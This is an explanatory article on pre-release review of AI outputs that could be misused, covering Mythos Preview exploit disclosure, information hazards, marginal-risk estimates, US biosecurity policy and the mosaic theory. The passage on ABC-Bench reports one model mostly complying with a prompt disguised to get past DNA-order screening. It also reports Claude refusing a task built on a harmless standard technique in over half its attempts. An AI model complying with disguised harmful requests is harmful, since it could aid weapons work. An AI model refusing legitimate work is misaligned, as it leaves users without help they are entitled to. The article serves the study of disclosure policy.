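# Pre-release review of AI outputs that could be misused

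## What review before release covers

In pre-release review, someone decides whether to release an AI system's output and, if so, when, to whom and in how much detail. Biologists and computer security researchers have made such decisions about human work for decades. AI systems now write proofs, attack programs and laboratory designs that are good enough to use, so the people who run these systems have to make those decisions too.

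In the spring of 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to decide how much to publish about software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet released. They had tested the model by asking it to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found thousands that appeared serious and wrote working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. One exploit, aimed at a web browser, combined four flaws to break through the barriers that should keep a web page away from the rest of the computer. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet. Publishing everything would have given attackers working tools, but publishing nothing would have left everyone else with no warning and no way to check Anthropic's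 claims about its model.

The team published some details and withheld others. They explained a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD step by step, because its developers had already repaired it. They described another flaw, in software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared cloud computer, without naming the product. For that flaw and others they published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) were stricter that December, when they announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld their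 methods.

### Terms

An output is anything an AI system produces, whether a text, a proof, a program, a design or a record of actions. A multi-step output is one whose use depends on several linked steps, such as the browser exploit or a laboratory procedure. The linking can be the dangerous part. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete one. A reviewer who looks at each step separately can miss combination harm, which is harm that several items allow together but none allows alone.

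An output is dual use if people can use it for both good and harm. A developer can run an exploit to see how serious a flaw is, but an attacker can run the same file. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described AI in general as dual use and suggested that researchers explore risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern. Almost everything that reaches a reviewer is dual use, so the label does little to help them decide whether to release an output. It is harder to judge the output's marginal risk, which is how much releasing it would add to what people can already do.

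In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters because AI outputs can look convincing but be wrong. A flawed proof is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, so a reviewer needs to know whether the output is correct. Checking an output can take longer than producing it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in an attack that the model had found in a week. A failed output may also still contain something true. Mythos Preview never produced a working exploit for the flaw in the cloud software, but Carlini and colleagues withheld the product's name because the flaw was real and an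 attacker could easily have used it to crash machines.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by the form the information takes. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without details, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others work on it. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which shortens a would-be attacker's search through countless possible methods. Redaction, the removal of chosen details before publication, works against data hazards. It is much less effective against idea and attention hazards, and an adversary who notices the gap may conclude that the missing information is valuable. Bostrom catalogued these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of information, so a reviewer who finds one in an output still has to decide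 whether to release it.

### Outputs, models and answers

Releasing a model, unlike releasing a single output, lets people produce documents that no reviewer has seen. A company can decide differently about the two, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, a text-writing model. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company held back the full model in February 2019 because it feared misuse, but in May it published a large dataset of texts from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the largest, which the public still could not run. In November OpenAI released the full model too, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

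A developer can also release a model but withhold the questions used to test it. Anthropic sold access to Claude Opus 4 but kept private the 33 questions it had used to test the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

Still, the two decisions affect each other. Once anyone can run a capable model, a laboratory gains little by withholding an output that others could quickly get from the same model. A plan to withhold a model can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, the numbers that make the model run. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

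Filtering answers in a live product is also separate from review before release. A program, or the model's own training, determines within moments whether a user gets an answer, usually before any person reads the exchange. Developers therefore judge filters by rates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the AI company xAI set itself the condition that a system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal test. Even if that rate is acceptable for a chat service, it could not serve as a standard for publication, because a laboratory with a hundred dangerous exploits could make four of them available to everyone and still meet it.

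Filters are also inconsistent. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on biology tasks, including one that involved getting past the screening DNA suppliers apply to orders, with a prompt worded to hide its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused that task every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mostly complied. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused in more than half of its attempts at a task built on a standard laboratory technique with many harmless uses. A person reviewing a single output can do things a filter can't, such as ask a specialist or cut one paragraph.

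Filters and review can still protect the same information. When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods, they also said they were strengthening their models' safeguards so that users could not get help with new attacks just by asking.

### What comes up for review, and who reviews it

AI systems can produce vulnerability reports and exploits in bulk, as the Mythos Preview tests showed. Proofs seldom need review before release, but one showing that a cipher is weaker than its designers believed would, for example, because it also shows how to attack the cipher.

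Review has more recently come to include molecular and genetic designs. In the ABC-Bench tests, agents outscored the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at writing code for a laboratory robot. The experts were biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience. Liu and colleagues then ran one model's scripts on a real robot in three experiments, with a human assistant passing error messages back to the model, and the DNA came out as intended each time. A reviewer can therefore no longer assume that such designs are only theoretical. However, this was a routine technique with published instructions, and the agents did worse on the task that had none.

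Evaluation questions are a borderline case because people write many of them, but developers face the same choice about whether to publish them. Developers may keep them private because the questions and answers could be dangerous, or because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. However, secrecy also makes the tests harder to assess. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that readers could not tell whether Anthropic's 33 private questions tested simple recall or something harder. It suggests publishing one example, with the hazardous parts removed if necessary.

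An agent transcript records what an AI system did while working toward a result, including its reasoning and dead ends. It can reveal more than the finished result because it shows how to get there. In July 2026, Anthropic published a transcript of the session in which Claude found the main idea for an attack on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Claude read earlier agents' notes and rejected several of its own ideas before finding the one that worked. The whole project used about a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than any reviewer could read.

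The laboratory that ran the model usually reviews first, because nobody else has the output yet. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a Google policy of reviewing research for potential abuse before making it available. Outside evaluators, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, decide how much of their own test material to publish. Most of the ABC-Bench team work at SecureBio. Software maintainers also have a say. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found, and lets the maintainers decide whether to issue a security advisory.

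After a controversy over experiments with H5N1 bird flu in 2011, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee that picks out worrying dual-use papers submitted to its journals for extra scrutiny. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, in an account published by the US National Academies, said that the society had asked authors for changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds. The government advisory board that considered the H5N1 papers, on which Imperiale also sat, first recommended leaving out the details of the mutations, but the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health did not follow its advice. Preprint servers, according to the National Academies, screen a manuscript and then release it at once, without peer review.

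Governments review some outputs before anyone else may see them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, describes controls on the release of sensitive information as a common national security practice around the world. It also reports that some critics suspect a blanket restriction may be unconstitutional.

### The possible decisions

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide a release into content, timing and distribution (who receives it). A reviewer can adjust any of these, so there are many options between full publication and withholding everything.

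| Decision | What happens | When a reviewer would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone gets the full output | It is useful, and attackers would gain little from it |
| Redact | Everyone gets the output without certain details | The danger lies in details that most readers do not need |
| Delay | Everyone gets the output later | Someone can remove the danger in the meantime, usually by repairing a flaw |
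| Restrict | Only approved readers get the full output | Some people need all of it, and someone can check who they are |
| Withhold | Nobody outside gets the output | The harm would be grave, and neither cuts, time nor vetting would reduce it enough |

Reviewers often combine redaction with delay. Carlini and colleagues redacted part of their account of a flaw in cloud software and delayed publishing the rest. In Anthropic's ledger, the entry for a flaw contains only a hash and a date until the software's maintainer has been told. Anthropic then adds more detail as the disclosure proceeds.

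Restricting access requires the most administration, because someone has to vet the applicants. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that trusted academic and government institutions do sensitive research through a monitored online service, with identity checks and detailed audits. The proposal concerns the use of AI agents, but a laboratory could use the same checks to control access to a document. The paper acknowledges the main objection, that restricted access concentrates power and wider access might bring countermeasures sooner. It argues that attackers may have the advantage for some risks, particularly biological ones.

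Partial release is close to ordinary practice. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few AI researchers always publish a system that others can run, and that many leave out the data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Outsiders therefore have trouble judging a laboratory's decision to withhold work, because a company can cite misuse as an excuse for keeping an advance to itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya think that established procedures for deciding what to release would reduce this suspicion. A hash helps a little by letting a laboratory show later that it had the document when it said it did, but outsiders still cannot judge in the meantime whether the reason for secrecy was good.

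## How reviewers judge a single output

A reviewer judges an output by estimating what people could do with it that they could not do before. How frightening the output looks is a poor guide to this, since textbooks may already contain all of an alarming document, and the one step that someone was missing may appear in a dull one. Most of the criteria for making this estimate come from biology and computer security, where people developed them to review work by humans.

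### The criteria

Severity is the harm that would follow if someone misused the output successfully. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A high score is not enough to decide whether to release an output, because information about a more severe threat can also do more good if it helps people defend against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares a flaw in Facebook with a flaw in a much smaller website. Publishing the Facebook flaw would do more harm if it mainly helped attackers, but also more good if it mainly helped defenders.

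Specificity is how exact the information is, and completeness is how much of the task it covers. An exploit for one flaw can be exact in every byte but still not get the attacker past the next barrier. For a multi-step output, a reviewer can check whether a reader could carry out each step from the text alone. The US definition of dual-use research of concern, which Atanda and colleagues adapt for information, covers work that someone could misapply with "no, or only minor, modification". Gaps in a procedure are less reassuring now than when officials wrote that definition, because a reader can ask an AI model to fill them.

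A reviewer also has to know what attackers could get anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe say attackers might discover the information themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it when another research group publishes it. They think reviewers should disregard the last possibility. If every laboratory publishes because another soon will, the information spreads sooner than it had to, even though each may be right that its own paper makes little difference. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a rule, but it overstates what one laboratory can achieve by withholding a result that its rivals are about to publish.

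Public information also varies in how easy it is to gather. When public facts are scattered across dozens of papers, an AI system that combines them into one procedure may save an attacker months of work. This is one way combination harm arises.

Most harmful uses also take skill and materials. Atanda and colleagues recount how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group built a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but never carried out the large-scale release it intended. Open journals were enough to start the programme, though it is unclear from this case how far the group could have got by relying on them.

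A reviewer who relies on DNA suppliers to stop dangerous orders should check whom the rules cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the new US screening system applies to federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it. Estimates of skill also go out of date, as AI agents' scores on DNA design in the ABC-Bench tests showed.

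Reviewers weigh the risks of an output against its benefits. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, whether a remedy exists and whether people will adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe leave the wider scientific and economic value of publication out of their analysis, so they warn that the analysis should be only one input to a decision. Atanda and colleagues have researchers also list benefits unrelated to the hazard, so that reviewers can see what would be lost if the output were restricted.

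Reversibility matters for both the harm and the decision. A company can restore a damaged website from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, or a document once people have copied it. A reviewer who withholds an output can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait when the estimates are uncertain, unless defenders need the information now. Sharing an output with a few people is also hard to reverse. One expert told Atanda and colleagues that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

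### Marginal risk as a sum

These criteria feed into an estimate of marginal risk. The reviewer divides possible misusers into groups, estimates the added harm from each and adds the results:

**Marginal risk = Σ (number in the group × change in each member's chance of success × harm per success)**

The Σ means "add up over all groups". Severe or irreversible damage raises the last term. Specific and complete instructions raise the chance of success after publication. Information that is already public raises the chance of success without publication, so publication changes the chance less. A lack of skill or materials lowers both chances. The reviewer then compares the total with the benefit of publishing, measured in the same units. If publication leads to a fix that stops some attacks, the reviewer can count the fix as a benefit or as a lower chance of success, but not both.

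Suppose an AI system has written an exploit for a flaw in office routers, and a laboratory is deciding whether to publish the exploit with an explanation. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Number | Chance of success without publication | Chance with publication | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2,000 | 0% | 0.1% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Skilled criminals | 100 | 2% | 7% | $2 million | $10 million |
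| State teams | 5 | 80% | 82% | $20 million | $2 million |

The marginal risk of publication is $14 million. If the benefit is $20 million, mostly because companies repair their routers sooner, the net benefit is $6 million.

Now suppose that 1% of novices would succeed instead of 0.1%, because AI assistants help them adapt the program. The added harm from novices rises to $20 million and the total to $32 million, so publication does $12 million more harm than good. Publication becomes harmful on balance once the novices' chance of success passes 0.4%, and no reviewer can reliably tell 0.1% from 0.4% in advance.

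The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to publish, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. If the laboratory published the explanation without the program, novices would gain nothing, the criminals' chance would rise by three percentage points instead of five, and the benefit would fall to $17 million. The marginal risk would then be $8 million, so the benefit would exceed it by $9 million. That is a better result than full publication under either assumption about novices. However, if an AI assistant could write the program from the explanation, withholding the program would achieve little.

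### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In the first version of the example, skilled criminals account for most of the added harm, because state teams usually succeed without the publication and novices usually fail even with it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them a "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone depends on what the publication contains. A ready-made exploit extends it down to people with very little expertise. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had extends it up to very capable attackers, who would not have found it themselves.

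Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to the debate over GPT-2, the text-writing model that OpenAI at first withheld. Supporters of openness had taken their arguments from computer security: attackers will develop the technology anyway, defenders need to study it, and secrecy offers little protection. Two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

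Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on conditions that software often meets and other fields may not. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publication helps them less. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. For some viruses, nobody has managed to make a vaccine. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a nuclear bomb, but it does not help neighbouring countries build stronger bunkers.

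They argued that AI misuse would often exploit weaknesses that are hard to fix, like those in physical locks, because AI systems imitate people and can therefore take advantage of ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software update can't change.

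Detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, found that the articles left after a detector had filtered the output were harder to catch, unless the detector had many of them to train on. A detector for faked voices might also require companies to monitor calls and put up with false alarms.

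Their last point was that large platforms such as Facebook employed many AI researchers, so these defenders were more likely than most attackers to discover an idea without the publication. Attackers would therefore learn more from publication than defenders would. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would.

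### How the argument fits later cases

Later cases support their reasoning better than they support the general contrast between AI and computer security. GPT-2 is little evidence either way, because OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse dates from before it released the full model.

The software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found are a computer security matter, even though an AI system found them. Anthropic's handling of them was largely consistent with Shevlane and Dafoe's account, since it explained a repaired flaw and withheld details of unrepaired ones. But almost all the flaws were still unrepaired. The case for openness about software flaws depends on quick repairs, and a system that finds thousands of flaws at once can find them faster than people can repair them.

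The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are also digital, but like the master-key problem, they may take far longer to fix than an ordinary software flaw. Replacing a widely used algorithm can mean changing every system that relies on it. Biological designs can be worse still, since there may be no remedy.

In these cases, the cost and speed of repair are a better guide than whether AI was involved. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research on AI methods, but AI outputs now belong to many fields. A reviewer should therefore ask how defence works in the field where someone would use the output. None of these cases cleanly tests the theory, because nobody can observe what would have followed from the opposite decision.

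### The US policy on dual-use research

The US government has had written criteria for biology since 2012 and has enforced them mainly through research funding. Its 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* defined two categories of research. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, Category 1 covered work with a listed agent or toxin that researchers could reasonably expect to produce a listed outcome, such as greater transmissibility or virulence. The work also had to meet the general definition of dual-use research of concern. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Only voluntary guidance covered computational research.

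According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

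The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research on a biological agent falls under this term if it could seriously harm society and if it aims at one of seven outcomes, produces one or runs a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
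- defeating immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Before an agency funds research that could produce one of these seven outcomes, an independent body must review it. Officials describe the change as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The policy's scope no longer depends on the old list of agents, although the outcomes closely follow earlier US criteria.

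The new policy gives much less guidance on whether to publish. It lets journal editors consider stricter review than usual for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, but does not require it. Researchers must describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal advises authors to identify such work there. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy gives them no test for recognising it. In its summary of the policy, the health department's preparedness office, ASPR (2026), adds that officials do not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

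The prohibition mostly does not cover purely computational work, even the use of software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy does apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. A laboratory could therefore publish an AI-generated design for an agent without breaching the funding ban, but a federally funded project to make the agent might breach it.

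The executive order called for a clear definition of the research covered, but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines several categories broadly and that stopping such research would weaken the response to outbreaks. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance to institutions. The executive order's suspension of federally funded, potentially dangerous research continues until that guidance and the new review arrangements are in place.

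### The Living Framework

Atanda and colleagues wrote their framework for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. The centre needed criteria for subjects such as AI in biology, but US policies at the time focused on listed agents. The framework also explicitly covers disclosure.

Researchers answer up to 10 questions while preparing a proposal. If the centre approves the project, they answer 16 more within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through. They go through both forms again before publication. The first form takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour. Researchers describe the hazardous information, who could exploit it and what benefits it might bring, and estimate how likely misuse is. They also consider whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it, although they may answer "I don't know".

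They then turn some of the answers into scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and consequence. After averaging and adjusting the scores, they find the project's place on a five-by-five grid. The grid leads to one of four recommendations:

- proceed without restrictions
- publish without the hazardous parts
- share the results only with selected people who need them
- do not conduct the research

For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 could go ahead, but the researchers would publish without the methods or sensitive data. Managers can depart from the grid and can ask a panel of internal and external experts for advice, but the centre makes the final decision.

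Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid works poorly for unlikely catastrophes. It puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band. For an event that would kill a million people, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases, so the reviewer again has to rely on the marginal-risk sum and its uncertain inputs.

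Under the US policy, by contrast, officials assessing whether research has the potential for a dangerous outcome exclude outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. This spares institutions from reviewing every remote possibility, but it could exclude a case in which a small probability of enormous harm accounts for most of the expected harm.

For an AI output, the Living Framework is the better starting point because its questions cover who could use the information and what they would gain. But it is built around a research project with a proposal, a midpoint and an end, and an AI system can produce a hazardous design in an afternoon, before anyone has completed the first form. Atanda and colleagues tried out their questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects. This gives some reason to think researchers can use the forms, but little evidence on whether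 the scores predict harm.

### Screening thousands of papers

A laboratory with many outputs to judge might ask an AI model to apply written criteria. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on research by humans in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They gathered the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share work before peer review. They narrowed these to 2,361 with a keyword search for dangerous agents, technical protocols and policy terms, then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent.

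The model gave each paper a score from 0 to 5 in 17 categories. Nine covered dual-use research, such as work that makes a pathogen more virulent or resistant to treatment, and three covered pandemic pathogens. Sharma and colleagues devised the other five themselves. These "governance" categories covered technical detail, including production methods and ways to obtain dangerous agents. The model scored each paper three times, with the categories in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 in any category.

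They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers: 114 in the dual-use categories, 142 in the pandemic categories and 53 in the governance categories. Some papers were in more than one group, and 13 met the threshold in all three. The most common dual-use concern was research on changing which species a pathogen can infect, found in 3.5% of the papers scored. These figures apply to papers that the keyword search had already picked out. If the other 1,361 matches resembled the sample, the model would flag about 1% of the whole collection.

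A paper could be flagged without containing usable instructions, because a score of 3 required only clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence. The instructions to the model included a worked example about a study comparing how H5N1 flu strains from a human, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The study was given a 3 for enhancement on the ground that comparing transmission "implies adaptation potential", although Sharma and colleagues define enhancement as deliberate. A reviewer using that threshold would stop many papers for their subject matter alone.

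The scores also depended heavily on the model. Across the keyword-matched papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 1.16, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave 0.19. Both models gave very low scores to unrelated papers, so they could at least recognise the general subject. Sharma and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's consistency between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Eight of the 17 categories reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached the 0.80 recommended for reliable ones. Agreement was lowest for routes to making or acquiring an agent (0.33) and details relevant to weapons (0.40), two categories that a reviewer would particularly want to judge correctly.

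Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure operational capability, meaning whether the information would enable someone to cause harm. They did not examine methods sections, where the most useful details tend to be, or check the scores against human judgements on a large scale. The study therefore supports using a model to choose papers for a specialist to read, but does not estimate the marginal risk of publishing any of them.

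### Why lists fit AI outputs badly

Researchers can check lists of agents and experiments quickly and know in advance whether their work needs review. But these lists cover only dangers that someone has already identified, and an AI system can design a protein or genetic sequence that appears on no list. Sharma and colleagues note that such designs fall outside the existing frameworks based on agents and pathogens. Officials recognised the problem before AI systems could produce these designs. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* acknowledges that research outside the scope of the older policies could also be of concern, and leaves institutions to decide whether to review it.

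The names in a text are also a poor guide to what it enables someone to do. A keyword search can flag a history of anthrax outbreaks and miss a dangerous method whose description uses none of the listed terms. Computer security has no equivalent of a short list of pathogens, because a routine-looking flaw in widely used software may matter more than an elaborate attack on a program that few people run.

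A list of outcomes, like the seven in the 2026 policy, works better for biological designs because it describes effects. A reviewer can ask whether a new protein would help a virus evade a vaccine even if nobody has named the protein. The answer may be only a prediction, though, since confirming it could require making the altered virus, the kind of experiment the policy is meant to stop.

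## Tests for content that is harmful only in combination

Lists of dangerous items are also little help against content that is harmful only in combination. Suppose one web page gives a family's address, another gives their holiday dates, and a third mentions their broken alarm. Each fact alone isn't much use to a burglar, but with all three he knows where to go and when.

Two other problems resemble combination harm but need different remedies. A 300-page report may contain a single working password, which is dangerous by itself, so the reviewer only has to find and delete it. A file of 10,000 stolen card numbers adds up many small harms, so deleting half of the numbers removes about half of the harm. With combination harm, the effect of a cut depends on which item the reviewer removes. Removing the address makes the burglar's other two facts almost useless, but if the reviewer removes the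 fact about the alarm instead, the burglar still knows which house will be empty.

For some kinds of data, mathematicians can measure what several releases reveal together, but a reviewer of a report or a design usually has to explain in words what the combination reveals.

### Classification by compilation

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out how US officials classify national security information, includes a test for content that is harmful only in combination. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

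A 1978 court case gives an example of such a relationship. Someone had asked the National Security Council for the titles of its policy memoranda since January 1969. Many of the titles were unclassified, but the council's list put them in chronological order. Officials argued that a foreign analyst could use the full list to work out which issues worried the government and how it reacted to world events. The court let the council withhold the list, but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Quist, in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (first published 1992), attributes the result to the dates and the sequence. A reviewer could therefore have removed the sensitive relationship and kept all the unclassified titles.

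An invented example shows what an official has to establish under the order. An AI agent reads planning notices, maintenance bulletins and job advertisements, all public, and produces a table of a city's power supply. The table shows that two military hospitals depend on the same cable, and that the cable's backup will be out of service for a week in March.

The official must first name the relationship, which here is that both hospitals will depend on one cable that week. The official must then check that no single source, such as one of the maintenance bulletins, already reveals it. The subject must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology and vulnerabilities of infrastructure relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official who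 has significant doubt about the need to classify the table must leave it unclassified. An official who does classify it must set a date or event for lifting the restriction, such as the end of the maintenance work.

An AI company cannot classify its own outputs this way, because only authorised officials can classify information, and only if the government owns or controls it or had it produced. But a company could ask the same questions. It could also adopt the order's ban on using secrecy to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, which would partly address the suspicion that companies cite misuse to protect commercial secrets.

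Long before 2009, officials disagreed about classifying compilations of unclassified information. In 1956 a committee set up by the Secretary of Defense called the Defense Department's practice of classifying them an "attempt to do the impossible". Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff that such compilations were unclassified.

Quist defended the commission's rule with what classification officials call the keystone principle. If someone cuts a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces, at least one piece must stay secret, or anyone could reassemble the picture. If a set of unclassified pieces reveals a secret, someone was wrong to leave one of them unclassified. To avoid this, Quist wrote, officials should assume every reader is an expert who knows all the related information already released.

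He also argued from arithmetic that because one unclassified item does no damage, any number of them do no damage in total. This argument fails because it assumes that the damage from a set of items is the sum of the damage from each, which is the point in dispute. The keystone principle is more persuasive, and the US Army has in effect applied it. A newspaper reporter had asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units when an Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial court ordered their release, reasoning that people could get around any ban on the full list by asking for one unit each. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1982. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify each unit's ratings.

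Withholding a key piece of information works only for someone who still controls that piece. When an AI system builds an output from published papers, every piece is already public, so a reviewer can withhold only the assembled version.

### The mosaic theory and its stopping point

Courts call the same idea the mosaic theory. US agencies often rely on it to withhold records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a request for the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour.

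The CIA had named the 59 institutions that consented, but withheld the names of the others and of all the individual researchers. The Court allowed this, holding that the researchers were intelligence sources and that a knowledgeable observer could often identify them from the name of the institution. This was a modest use of the theory, because the inference took a single step from a specific fact to a specific secret. But the Court also wrote that the CIA director's decisions deserved "great deference", because the director knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. It added that even explaining why information must stay secret might help a foreign intelligence agency.

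In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) argues that few people deny that insignificant facts can become significant together, but that what this justifies is controversial. David Pozen, then a law student, examined the mosaic theory in a 2005 article for the *Yale Law Journal* and objected to its "limitless character" in a radio interview that year, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. Almost any fact could become dangerous in combination with some other fact, and someone requesting information can hardly disprove a claim about what an unknown enemy might do with it. Pozen expected agencies to turn to the theory when their other arguments were weak.

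His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a case about deportation hearings after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The government closed a whole category of hearings to the press and public, arguing that enemies might piece together what they heard. The court accepted this without requiring the government to show what was sensitive about each hearing.

Quist repeats a puzzle from 1982 that illustrates the same difficulty. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are secret. Is a list of 23 locations secret? Is a list of 498?

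Pozen argued that courts should respect plausible claims but reject unrealistic ones. He pointed to *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, then the only information-request case in which a mosaic theory argument had failed. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on searches that the FBI carried out without immediately notifying their targets. The government argued that adversaries could use the figures to avoid such searches. The court did its own analysis, found the claim too weak and ordered the release.

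Courts seldom seem this demanding. Perlin (2020) graded the quality of agencies' submissions in cases about classified records and found that courts upheld secrecy claims despite substandard submissions 76.2% of the time. The quality of a submission had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The figure covers claims about classified information in general, so it is not a success rate for the mosaic theory, but it suggests that judges are an unreliable check on the theory.

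A better limit is to require reviewers to state how the items are related and what damage they could do together. If the fear is that an enemy could destroy nearly all the missiles in one strike, then a list of silos becomes sensitive when it is long enough to make that strike possible. Reviewers can disagree about how many silos that takes, but they can estimate the number. No one could estimate it if the claim were only that some enemy might find some use for the list.

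Reviewers can also try to combine the pieces themselves. The D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) describes an FBI test called Operation Mosaic. In 1982, William Webster, the bureau's director, wrote about the test and described how people could combine a released record with other releases, or with their own knowledge, to learn about sensitive sources and investigations. In *Operation Mosaic*, a request for the FBI's records of the test, Gradecki (2016) wrote that the bureau had never published the results. The FBI replied that it had no matching documents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the combinations worked or how much inside knowledge they required.

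### United States v. Progressive

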